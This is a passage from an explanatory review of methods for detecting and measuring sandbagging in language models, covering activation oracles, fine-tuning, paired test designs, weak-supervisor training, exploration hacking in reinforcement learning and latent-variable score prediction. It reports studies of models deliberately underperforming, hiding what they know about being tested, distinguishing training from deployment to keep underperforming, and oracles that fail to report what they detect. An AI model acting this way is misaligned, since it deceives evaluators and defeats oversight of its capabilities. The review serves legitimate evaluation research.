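However, prefilling alone was sometimes enough. It raised Qwen's MMLU score to 67.8%, higher than switching off heads did. On the password-locked and circuit-broken Mistral models, switching off heads too added at most about half a point over prefilling alone, so an evaluator who tried only prefilling would have learned nearly as much about those models.

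### Asking another model to read the activity

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's internal activity. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), it receives the activity but not the text that produced it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a copy of the original model as the oracle, then recorded the studied model's activity partway through its layers and fed it into the oracle's first layer. They asked the oracle whether the studied model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, then repeated the question with the options reversed in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

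Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that its oracles achieved the best results yet on three of four auditing tasks, which included uncovering secret knowledge and misalignment that fine-tuning had introduced. They did so even though they had not been trained on activity from the fine-tuned models.

Sandbagging seems to be harder to detect. Agarwal and Agarwal (2026), cited by Soopal and colleagues, found that activation oracles detect sandbagging induced by a prompt but not sandbagging induced by fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that the oracle detects the instruction to fail that a prompted model has just processed. Detecting the instruction would be little help in practice, because an evaluator can usually read the prompt. A fine-tuned model has no such instruction and may choose wrong answers without any internal state that resembles a plan to fail.

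Fine-tuning a model to underperform can leave a trace in its internal activity. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that found a strong anomaly when a Gemma-2 model fine-tuned this way processed ordinary multiple-choice questions, without anyone having to read its answers. But this was one model, and an anomaly shows only that fine-tuning has affected how the model handles such questions, not how well it could answer them.

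An oracle may also fail to report something it has detected. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles trained on the activity of models that were keeping a word secret. These oracles could find the word but didn't report it. An oracle's report that a model isn't withholding anything is therefore weak evidence, as is the model's own denial.

### Why not simply fine-tune?

Tan and colleagues note in their ethics statement that both of their methods require access to the model's weights, and that anyone with the weights can already bring out hidden abilities by fine-tuning. They use this to argue that publishing the methods is safe, but it is also an objection to using them, since an evaluator with the weights could fine-tune the model instead.

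*The Elicitation Game* and Taylor and colleagues' auditing game both support the objection, since fine-tuning was the most effective method overall in each. Fine-tuning also worked on one circuit-broken Mistral model, while Tan and colleagues' single-layer edits restored none of their circuit-broken models.

Fine-tuning can be erratic when there are few examples, though. With four demonstrations, fine-tuning all of Qwen3-32B's weights gave an average MMLU score of 63.6%, with a standard deviation of 19 points between trials. When Niyigaba and colleagues instead trained adjustments to their selected heads on the same number of demonstrations, the average was 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With 16 demonstrations, full fine-tuning did better than adjusting the heads, at 73.8% against 71.5%. Adjusting the heads is itself a kind of fine-tuning, so these results support training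 fewer parameters when examples are scarce.

The case for adding noise or switching off heads is stronger when it is unclear whether a gain from fine-tuning came from new learning. Some of the benign models' gains in the auditing game, for instance, may have. Adding noise to a model or switching off some of its heads can't teach it chemistry. If either one raises its chemistry score well above chance, and the gain holds on fresh questions, new learning is a very unlikely explanation.

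Changing a model's internals would have an advantage over training on demonstrations when nobody can write a correct one, though the evaluator must still be able to mark the answers. For example, an expert might recognise a good experimental design without being able to produce one. But reinforcement learning can use the same judgements, provided the model succeeds often enough to earn some rewards. The case for changing the internals is therefore strongest for tasks that the model almost never gets right and that nobody can demonstrate. Nearly all of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, which don't cover such tasks because the answer key could serve as training data.

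## Estimating what a model would score if it tried

To say that a model scored 30 points below its ability, an evaluator needs to know what it would have scored if it had tried. Nobody can observe that score when the model didn't try, so it is a missing counterfactual. Evaluators have to use some other score as a baseline instead, and any error in the baseline carries over into the result:

baseline − observed score = (true score − observed score) + (baseline − true score).

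A model's true score here is what it would get if it tried. Suppose a model scores 40% but its true score is 70%. An evaluator who uses a baseline of 60% to estimate the true score would find a shortfall of 20 points instead of 30. If the true score were 40%, the same baseline would suggest a 20-point shortfall even though the model had done its best.

| Baseline | How the evaluator gets it | Bridging assumption |
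|---|---|---|
| Plain condition | Ask the same model the same questions without giving it a reason to do badly | The model tries in the plain condition, and the two conditions don't differ in any other way that matters |
| Weaker model | Give the test to a weaker model known to be honest | The suspect model is at least as good at this task |
| Earlier version | Test a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) or the base model, as it was before fine-tuning | The earlier version wasn't withholding, and later training didn't damage the ability |
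| Trained score | Fine-tune a copy on verified answers and test it on new questions | Training ends the withholding without teaching the skill |

Evaluators can also predict a score from the model's results on other tests, which requires a statistical model of how abilities go together.

### The same question with and without a reason to do badly

In a paired design, the model answers every question under two conditions, and the evaluator compares the two results for each question. In an invented example, a model answers each of four questions ten times without a note and ten times with a note warning that high scorers will be retrained.

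| Question | Right answers, plain | Right answers, with the note | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The note lowers the score by 20 percentage points on every question. If the evaluator had instead asked questions 1 and 2 plainly and questions 3 and 4 with the note, the scores would have been 95% and 25%, an apparent drop of 70 points. If the evaluator had asked questions 3 and 4 plainly and questions 1 and 2 with the note, the note would have seemed to raise the score by 30 points. Pairing removes this error because each question's difficulty affects both scores equally.

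It also reduces random error. For scores *A* and *B* in the two conditions,

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*),

and the covariance is positive when the same questions are hard in both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which is about comparing two models, works through a case in which pairing reduces the variance from 1/6 to 1/9. An evaluator could then reach the same precision with a third fewer questions. Averaging several answers per question helps too. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per question, and 3.5 after averaging answers from five consecutive checkpoints.

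*Propensities Please* applies the paired design to Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, using 135 data-analysis questions. The system prompt gave Kimi the goal of helping as many users as possible and told it to underperform covertly on dangerous-capability tests, because a high score would lead to retraining that stopped it from helping anyone. In the plain condition, Kimi saw only the question. In the other condition, a note said that the question was part of a test for research sabotage, that Kimi had already reached the limit of 10 right answers, and that models that exceeded the limit would have capabilities removed.

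Leaving out the questions Kimi got wrong in the plain condition matters because a model can't withhold an answer it doesn't have. Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 easy questions and 30 of 100 hard ones, and deliberately fails half of those it can answer. Its score would fall by 45 points on the easy test and 15 on the hard one. Counting only the questions it got right in the plain condition gives a deliberate failure rate of 50% on both tests.

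When Kimi saw the note, it deliberately failed 43% of the 110 questions that counted. It never did so in the plain condition. Its written reasoning shows that it doubted the note about half the time. It nearly always answered honestly when it doubted the note and nearly always failed on purpose when it believed it. The researchers then fine-tuned Kimi on invented documents that described the sabotage test as real, and the rate rose to 96% of 116 questions. They reran the plain condition on the fine-tuned model so that questions it could no longer answer didn't count as sandbagging.

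These rates show that a paired test can miss a good deal of withholding if the model doesn't believe the reason it is given. Kimi was instructed to underperform, so the rates don't indicate how often ordinary models do.

The study had another model read Kimi's reasoning to separate deliberate failures from chance errors. Where the reasoning is unavailable or unreliable, an evaluator could use the null test from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. If a model answers a set of questions correctly in one run without the note, then gets 12% of them wrong in a second run without it and 40% wrong with it, chance explains about 12 of those 40 percentage points.

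The remaining 28 points might still not be deliberate, because a threatening note could distract an honest model. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes tests that control for this. The researchers used a plain prompt, a prompt telling the model to underperform, and a prompt warning that the test is high-stakes and that they will check answers closely for errors. The third prompt matches the adversarial tone of the second but doesn't tell the model to do badly. If scores fell equally under both, the tone would be the likelier cause.

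The scoring method can also mislead. *Model organisms of sandbagging in the wild* compares answers to pairs of paraphrased questions, one of them malicious, from a health benchmark that tends to reward longer answers. When the two answers contradicted each other, the answer to the malicious question was no less likely to give good advice. A lower total score could therefore come from shorter answers rather than worse advice.

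The bigger weakness is that the model may suspect a test even in the plain condition. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. If a model suspects a test in both conditions and holds back equally in both, the difference between its scores is zero.

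Casual wording may keep a model from recognizing a test and deliberately underperforming. In *Playing dumb*, researchers told three models to sandbag on evaluations, then asked them casually worded questions. Adding a prefix that identified the questions as an evaluation cut accuracy by at least 50%, so the models had apparently not recognized most of the casual questions as a test. But questions on dangerous subjects look like a test in any wording, so casual wording may not show what a model would score on them if it tried.

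### A weaker model known to be honest

If a generally stronger model scores 40% on a test and a weaker, trusted model scores 45%, the stronger one seems to have scored at least 5 points below what it could. This baseline takes little effort and needs only black-box access to the stronger model. The weaker model's score is also free of sandbagging, if the evaluator is right to trust that model.

It is difficult to infer what one model could score from another model's result. Larger models sometimes do worse without withholding anything, as they did at tic-tac-toe in the auditing game, so a 5-point difference may reflect only different strengths. The reference model's score is also usually much too low a baseline. If the suspect could have scored 80%, it withheld 40 points rather than the 5 that the comparison shows. A model that imitates the reference model's answers would show no shortfall,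 which is roughly how Cedar escaped suspicion in phase one.

A more capable reference model would set a higher baseline, but evaluators would have less reason to assume that the suspect model can match it, and perhaps less reason to trust the reference model.

### Earlier versions of the same model

Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself avoids most of the differences between model families. The evaluator gives both versions the same questions and looks for questions that the earlier version got right and the current one gets wrong.

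But training often makes models fail questions they could previously answer. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 fine-tuned models with their base models on two maths tests and a science test. The share of questions that the base model solved and the fine-tuned model failed ranged from 6.1% to 16%, averaged across the tests. Most of the fine-tuned models still improved overall. One of them, OpenR1-7B, rose from 42.5% to 56.6% on olympiad problems even though it lost correct answers on 9.2% of the questions. An evaluator could mistake such losses for sandbagging, even in a model whose overall score had risen.

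Li and colleagues also saved eight checkpoints while training three models themselves, by supervised fine-tuning and by RL. Between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions in a test were answered correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end. The highest figures come from GPQA, where guessing could explain much of the effect. Each question has four options, and a model that guessed afresh at each checkpoint would show about 65%. The olympiad problems are harder to guess, and there the range was 15% to 19%, which is still too much forgetting to ignore. Taking the best result from any checkpoint would therefore inflate the baseline with lucky guesses and abilities that the final model may have lost.

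Some abilities that a model seems to have forgotten are still present but hidden. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text that omitted some of its rules. After the early stage of fine-tuning, the network relearned the omitted rules at most levels of the grammar faster than a new network could learn them. Relearning took longer the longer fine-tuning had lasted. At the lowest level of the grammar, relearning was slower than starting from scratch. When a model stops answering correctly, the ability may therefore be suppressed or fading, and either can happen without the model deciding to underperform.

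The baseline can also be too low. An old checkpoint lacks whatever the model learned later, and a base model may do badly because it hasn't learned to follow instructions. If the withholding began before the checkpoint was saved, it lowers the baseline too. Outside evaluators often can't run this comparison because they need the developer to share earlier versions.

### Training on verified answers

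A model that deliberately underperforms can ignore a prompt, but it will find it harder to keep underperforming while training adjusts its weights towards good answers. This was the idea behind training on one demonstration in the auditing game. According to Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, if a model trains on enough good examples from another source, and the test resembles the training, its score should reach the standard of the examples or the model's ability to imitate them, whichever is lower.

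Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on a grandmaster's chess moves. If the model still plays below grandmaster level, it probably couldn't play at that level before. If it now matches the grandmaster, it might already have been able to play better, because the training examples don't show it anything stronger. The resulting estimate of the model's ability can therefore be too low even when training works perfectly.

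The first inference can also be wrong, because a model might fail to imitate human hackers yet break into computers in a way that suits it better, such as by dividing the task differently. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* raises the related worry that future models may reason in idiosyncratic English or without words, which would make it hard for anyone else to write reasoning for them to imitate.

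Good examples are hardest to find when the model is better at the task than the people checking it. Ryd and colleagues (2026), from the research programme MATS, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic, tested whether training could still recover withheld ability then. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* reports the results.

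A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers when its system prompt told it to, which it did up to 90% of the time. A blue team then tried to recover the model's ability on olympiad maths, science questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark and programming problems from Code Contests. The blue team had ten verified answers and otherwise relied on a weak supervisor, GPT-4o-mini, or a very weak one, Llama 3.1-8B. A supervisor could write answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or grade the model's attempts for RL. To make the blue team's task harder, the study let the red team know the blue team's methods and train against them.

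| Training | Share of true ability recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on the weak supervisor's answers | 85% to 94% |
| SFT on the very weak supervisor's answers, maths | 40% |
| SFT on ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| RL alone, graded by a weaker supervisor | No real gain in nearly all maths runs |
| RL alone, on ten verified answers | Failed |
| SFT on a supervisor's answers, then RL | 88% to 99%, even with the very weak supervisor |

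Ten verified answers were enough for a fairly good baseline. More surprisingly, answers from a weaker model worked almost as well, provided that model wasn't too weak. Redwood Research's argument doesn't guarantee this, because it only covers performance up to the standard of the examples. Redwood also warns that relying on a model to outperform its teacher seems dangerous if the model is scheming. In maths, adding RL made up most of the difference, raising the result with the very weak supervisor from 40% to 88%.

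The recovery depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When the red team let it tell them apart, SFT followed by RL with the very weak supervisor recovered only 36% in maths, down from 88%, and 60% in science, down from 99%. In some runs, SFT reduced the sandbagging and RL then partly brought it back, because the model learned to answer correctly in training while remaining able to underperform afterwards. An evaluator who can mark the answers could still learn something from such a model by scoring its first attempt at each new training question, but not if they had only a weak grader, whose marks they couldn't trust.

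As with the password-locked models, the withholding came from narrow fine-tuning and may be easier to remove than a habit a model developed on its own. The tasks were also short, so the study doesn't cover a model that secretly spoils one step of a long project.

### Why reinforcement learning alone failed

RL can only strengthen answers that the model produces and the grader rewards, and in this study each half of that process failed.

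When a weaker supervisor graded the model's answers, training made them more convincing but not more accurate, so the reward rose while the true score didn't. For example, if a grader approved 70% of right answers, because it couldn't follow some of them, and 90% of wrong answers written to persuade, RL would train the model to persuade.

With the ten verified answers, the grading was sound, but the model never strayed far enough from its usual wrong answers to try the right ones. Researchers call this exploration hacking when a model does it deliberately. A common RL method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), shows why it is so effective. The model answers the same question several times, and in the simplest version each answer's effect on training depends on

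advantage = its reward − the average reward of the group.

If one answer in 16 is right and earns a reward of 1, its advantage over the average is 15/16 and training makes it more likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. A model that answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of getting even one right answer in 16 attempts at each of ten questions. Occasional slips on other questions don't help, and neither do questions the model always gets right, since those advantages are also 0.

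Models with no motive to withhold ability fail in the same way. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the task was too hard for the model and the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), four training methods never earned a reward on a hard task, although two of them ran about five times longer than the others. All four worked when the model started with a success rate of about 20%. Models without hidden abilities can also settle on a rewarded shortcut. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that agents did this without ever trying the intended behaviour, and that a prompt encouraging them to explore only delayed the shortcut. RL's failure to raise a score therefore supports neither the conclusion that the model is sandbagging nor the conclusion that it lacks the ability.

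Redwood Research argues that exploration hacking is easiest when a model knows exactly what to avoid and does something very different instead. For example, a model that knows of an unpublished flaw in Linux can leave it out of every answer, and RL would be very unlikely to find the flaw by accident. Avoiding a good approach is harder when the model doesn't know which of several will work.

SFT helps because it makes the model produce some right answers, which RL can then reward. A similar approach works for honest models. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small model never wrote a program that passed every test, and ordinary GRPO didn't improve it. The researchers first rewarded it for the share of tests passed. After this stage it still fully solved fewer than 1% of problems, but when they went back to rewarding only full solutions, it eventually solved nearly all of them.

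This success complicates using SFT followed by RL to estimate a baseline. The small model had no known hidden skill, so training probably taught it much of what it could do by the end. Redwood Research also warns that measures against exploration hacking can accidentally teach a model things it didn't know. Ryd and colleagues could check their results against the known ability of gpt-oss-120b, but an evaluator with an unfamiliar model has no such reference. Training an honest model of similar ability in the same way would give the evaluator some idea of how much of the gain is new learning.

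### Which way each baseline errs

Ruling out sandbagging in any of the four baselines requires an assumption. The weaker model's score comes closest to avoiding the problem, because that model can perform at full ability even if the suspected model never does, but the evaluator then has to assume that the suspected model is at least as able. The other three baselines come from the suspected model or a modified copy of it, so the sandbagging they are supposed to reveal could also lower them.

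Unlike the rest, the plain condition uses the current model's weights, so its score can overstate the model's abilities only through luck, leaked answers or cheating. An earlier version may have abilities that the current model has lost, and a trained copy may have learned new ones.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test, 62% in the plain condition and 75% after SFT and RL. An evaluator deciding how strong the safeguards should be can reasonably plan for 75%. An evaluator who wants to claim that the model withheld ability can attribute at most the 22 points between 40% and 62% to withholding, and only after ruling out chance and the tone of the prompt.

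## Inferring an underlying ability from a pattern of scores

If changing the prompt or training the model doesn't give an evaluator a trustworthy baseline, they can still predict the model's score from its results on other tests. A model that does well on maths, physics and programming will probably do well on engineering too, so a very low engineering score needs an explanation. To quantify this, researchers treat ability as a latent variable, a quantity they can't measure directly but can estimate from the pattern it produces in test scores.

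### One ability and many questions

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, links a test-taker's ability to its chance of answering a particular question correctly. In a common version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test and *b* is the difficulty of the question, measured on the same scale. The discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals *b*, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

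If a question has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1, and a model has θ = 2, then *a*(θ − *b*) = 1.5 and exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, so the chance of a right answer is 1 / 1.22, or about 82%. On a harder question with the same *a* but *b* = 3, the model's chance would be about 18%.

Evaluators see a model's answers but not θ, so they have to estimate θ from the answers. If they already know *a* and *b* from other models' results, they can infer that a model that gets 82% of such questions right has a θ of about 2. When the questions differ, software searches for the θ that makes the whole pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Two models that each get half their questions right can therefore receive different estimates if one of them took a harder test. No value of θ fits well when a model fails easy questions but passes hard ones, so a poor fit is one way to notice the pattern left by a model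 that deliberately fails questions at random.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every θ and every *b* leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a θ of 2 is meaningful only relative to other models and questions.

### From many benchmarks to a few numbers

It takes more than one number to describe a model that is good at programming and poor at common sense. Principal component analysis shows how many are needed. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first principal component is the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining differences while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

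Suppose scores on a maths benchmark and a coding benchmark vary equally across models and have a correlation of 0.8. The first principal component is then proportional to the sum of the two scores and accounts for (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90% of the variance. The second, which separates maths specialists from coding specialists, is proportional to the difference between the scores and accounts for the other 10%. A model that is equally strong at both has a high value on the first component and near zero on the second.

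In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used such components to forecast other results. They collected the scores of 77 base models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and use of several languages. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes with similar training. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. If the eight benchmarks had been unrelated and equally variable, three components would have accounted for only 37.5%.

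An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from the computation that went into training it. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same computation, so researchers usually have to fit a separate law to the three to five models of one family. Ruan and colleagues put the components in between:

components ≈ (family's efficiency) × log(training computation) + (family's starting point)

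score on a new task ≈ σ(weighted sum of the components + constant),

where σ is the S-shaped function from the item-response formula. Only the efficiency and the starting point depend on the family, so models from every family can help to fit the second equation. It doesn't need the training computation either, which makes it usable for models like GPT-4 whose developers keep that figure secret. They called the result an observational scaling law, because it relies on existing models and requires no new training.

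Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and used them to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones. Earlier researchers had called some of the target tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, "emergent" because the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. The components predicted these scores much better than training computation did. On two collections of agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from much weaker models. They also published their curves in May 2024, so they could not adjust them to fit scores from later models. That September, the predictions held up well against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B.

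The method can also forecast part of the elicitation gap. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to models' scores on school maths problems when the models worked without a chain of thought, and another to their scores when they used one. The distance between the curves is the expected gain from that form of elicitation. They could predict both curves for strong models from the scores of weak ones, and the gain grew markedly with model ability.

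### How accurate the predictions are

A predicted score is more useful if the evaluator knows how far off it might be. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, calculated this for 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. They settled on four underlying skills. A model's level in each skill depends on its family, its size and the amount of text it trained on, and the skills determine its score through an item-response curve with an allowance for guessing:

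expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + exp(−η)).

Here η is a weighted sum of the model's skills plus a constant for the benchmark, and *g* is the score that guessing would give. On four-option questions *g* is 0.25, so the 82% in the earlier example would become 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.82, or about 86%.

Cai and colleagues then withheld several models, such as Llama 3 70B, from the data but kept smaller versions of them. For each benchmark they calculated a range that should contain the withheld model's score 95% of the time, and nearly all did. Most of the ranges were narrow, but those for GPQA and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short narratives, were wide because scores on those two don't rise cleanly with model size. An unexpectedly low score on GPQA is therefore weaker evidence than an equally low score on most of the other benchmarks.

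These were open models on two public leaderboards. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered published results for 84 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 benchmarks. Only 23% of the possible scores were available. Their program, BenchPress, estimates the rest using two factors. It first converts each percentage *s* to ln(*s* / (100 − *s*)), so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%.

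One test of BenchPress hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the other half. The median error was 4.6 points, but a few predictions were very wrong. A second test predicted the scores of 27 newer models using only older models' scores and five of each new model's own. The median error was 4.83 points, and it fell to 2.57 with ten scores. Both figures from the second test somewhat understate the error, because they count the scores BenchPress had already seen as predictions with no error.

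Some of the error may come from the tests rather than the models. Developers reported about four in five of the scores themselves, using different prompts, reasoning budgets and harnesses. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that changing the harness can shift a score by more than five points.

The first factor in BenchPress tracks general strength, and all 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, condenses many benchmark results into a single number of this kind. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on it, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167, according to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Like θ, these scores are informative only relative to one another.

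A single number is convenient for tracking progress, but it leaves out a model's particular strengths. Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention an analysis by Burnham (2025) that divided the index's data into a general axis and a remainder specific to each developer. In their own data, two factors predicted hidden scores better than one. The second factor separates benchmarks on coding and long documents from benchmarks on competition maths and web search. Such differences would matter to an evaluator predicting a hacking score.

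### When a score is lower than predicted

Suppose a model's other results suggest that θ = 2, and a new test has 200 questions, each with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 1. The predicted score is 82%, but the model gets 55%.

One source of error is the luck of which questions the model happens to get right. Its standard error is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 200) = 0.027, or 2.7 points.

The score is 27 points, or about 10 standard errors, below the prediction. Luck of this kind would almost never produce a gap that large.

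But the prediction may also be wrong. The evaluator has only estimated θ and the difficulty of the questions, and honest models have uneven strengths. Suppose that predictions for honest models on this test have an error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(10² + 2.7²) = 10.4 points, and 27 / 10.4 = 2.6.

The figure to report is therefore 2.6 standard deviations rather than 10. The figure of 10 is evidence only that the model's true success rate on these questions is below 82%, which would also be the case if the model had done its best and the prediction was too high. The figure of 2.6 is based on a comparison with the gaps found in honest models. If the test had 20,000 questions and the score was still 55%, the deviation would be 99 standard errors with sampling error alone and 2.7 standard deviations with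 the prediction error included, and the evaluator would have learned almost nothing new about whether the model was holding back.

If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest model falls this far below its prediction about once in 200 tests. That would be fairly suspicious on a single test chosen in advance. But an evaluator who checked 20 tests on each of 50 honest models would expect four or five results like it.

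The 10 points are invented but plausible. A median error of 4.6 points, as in BenchPress, would correspond to a standard deviation of about 6.8 if the errors followed a bell curve. Heavy tails make large errors more common than they would be under a bell curve. The best way to find the right number for a particular test is to predict the scores of several models known to be honest and measure how far off the predictions are.

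Interpreting the gap as withheld ability also requires assuming that the model did its best on the *other* tests. If it underperformed on all of them, the estimate of θ and the predicted score would both be too low, and no anomaly would appear. The method is better suited to a model that underperforms only on one topic, such as hacking. It can also wrongly flag a model that withheld nothing. If answers to the other tests had leaked into the training data, the predicted score would be too high and an ordinary result would look suspicious. Refusals or an unsuitable harness could also cause a real shortfall, so a large deviation is mainly useful for identifying which test deserves more elicitation.

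### Building in what each task demands

Item response theory and principal components both describe a model by comparing it with other models, so adding new models can change the estimates for old ones. With principal components, researchers must also work out afterwards what each component represents. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by starting from what each task demands.

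Suppose an agent in a simulated arena fails to fetch a reward hidden behind one of three walls. It may lack object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. It may also have forgotten which wall to look behind, or be unable to steer around the wall. If it succeeds both on tasks that need only memory and on tasks that need only navigation, a lack of object permanence becomes the most likely explanation.

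To do this with many tasks at once, the researchers list the features that make each task hard and specify how those features combine with abilities to produce success or failure. They first tried this on 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents had to find rewards in a 3D arena. In simplified form, the link was

P(success) ≈ σ(navigation ability − distance of the reward) × σ(visual ability − smallness of the reward),

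with adjustments for noise, for rewards behind the agent and for a preference for turning left or right. The two parts multiply because good eyesight is no use to an agent that can't move. If an agent has a 90% chance of coping with the distance and a 50% chance of coping with the size, it has a 45% chance of success. The calculation starts with a wide range of possible ability levels and shifts probability towards those that best explain the agent's results. It needs only that agent's results, although it needs many of them.

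Nobody knew the competitors' true abilities, so Burden and colleagues ran a second study on simulated agents of known design. One team created 30 agents with set strengths and weaknesses and generated their results on a battery of object-permanence tests. A second team, which didn't know the designs, tried to infer them from the results and described about 75% of the agents correctly. The second team did particularly well with agents that had object permanence but failed for another specific reason.

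The team's analysis didn't detect the "fraudsters", agents that appeared to understand that hidden objects still exist (object permanence) but were using tricks such as going to where they had last seen the reward. Another agent could find hidden rewards only in tasks with cups. The team hadn't included the type of task as a feature, so the analysis attributed this agent's failures on other tasks to a lack of object permanence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents whose design used only features included in the analysis.

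This is a better check than predicting held-out scores, because the researchers could compare the estimated abilities with the real ones. But the agents were simulated, and the method worked well only when the list of features was complete. Someone using it on a language model that deliberately fails dangerous questions would have to include "looks dangerous" as a feature, or the failures would look like missing skill. Listing the demands of every question also takes detailed knowledge of the subject, whereas BenchPress needs only a table of scores.

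### Is the factor a real ability?

A factor can predict scores well without being an ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic skill rise together because all three increase with age. The first principal component of these measurements would predict each of them fairly well, but it would mostly reflect age. Whether a factor matches the name researchers give it is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

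*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that a factor extracted from benchmark scores may be little more than a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better on nearly everything. Kearns applies this criticism to both ordinary factor analysis and Ruan and colleagues' components. Kearns instead proposes a statistical model in which size can influence abilities and abilities can influence scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, this approach removed a dominant factor that seemed to represent size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

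The objection only slightly weakens the anomaly calculation, because a factor that mostly reflects size can still predict a score. (The link between size and performance also lets outsiders guess a model's undisclosed size.) The objection matters much more when someone labels a factor "reasoning" and concludes that a model with a high value on it can reason.

The labels are also partly a matter of choice. Suppose a model is 3 units above average at maths and 1 unit above average at coding. We could equally describe it as having a general ability of 2 and a lean towards maths of 1, since 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. Both descriptions reproduce the scores exactly, so we could not choose between them however many scores we had. Cai and colleagues face the same ambiguity with their four skills, and resolve it by requiring each of four chosen benchmarks to measure only one skill. Their "common-sense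 reasoning" is therefore defined as whatever the benchmark HellaSwag measures.

Even the number of abilities and the relations between them are hard to establish. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares six possible structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. In the table, misfit is a standard measure of how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better. AUROC measures how well a structure distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones, using answers left out of the fitting.

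| Structure | Misfit | AUROC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One general ability that influences six narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six related abilities, no general one | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general ability plus six unrelated narrower ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| One general ability plus six related narrower ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

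A structure with one general ability and six unrelated narrower ones does best overall. The structure that fits the data most closely predicts held-out answers poorly, which suggests that it has fitted chance patterns. But a structure with six unrelated abilities and no general one predicts held-out answers as well as the best overall structure does, and only the correlations between benchmarks count against it. Successful prediction therefore can't by itself show that models have a general ability.

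Some questions remained correlated after Hardy and colleagues had accounted for the abilities, whichever structure they tried. Such questions partly repeat one another, so a test that contains them provides less information than one with the same number of independent questions. If the 200 questions in the earlier example came in 50 groups of four, and a model always got all four right or all four wrong, the sampling error would double to 5.4 points and the deviation would fall from 2.6 to about 2.4. The same caution applies to the number of models, since many leaderboard entries are slightly altered copies of a few originals.

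They also found that information about who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture or type of post-training. This probably reflects differences in training and documentation, but none of it is the ability the benchmarks are meant to measure.

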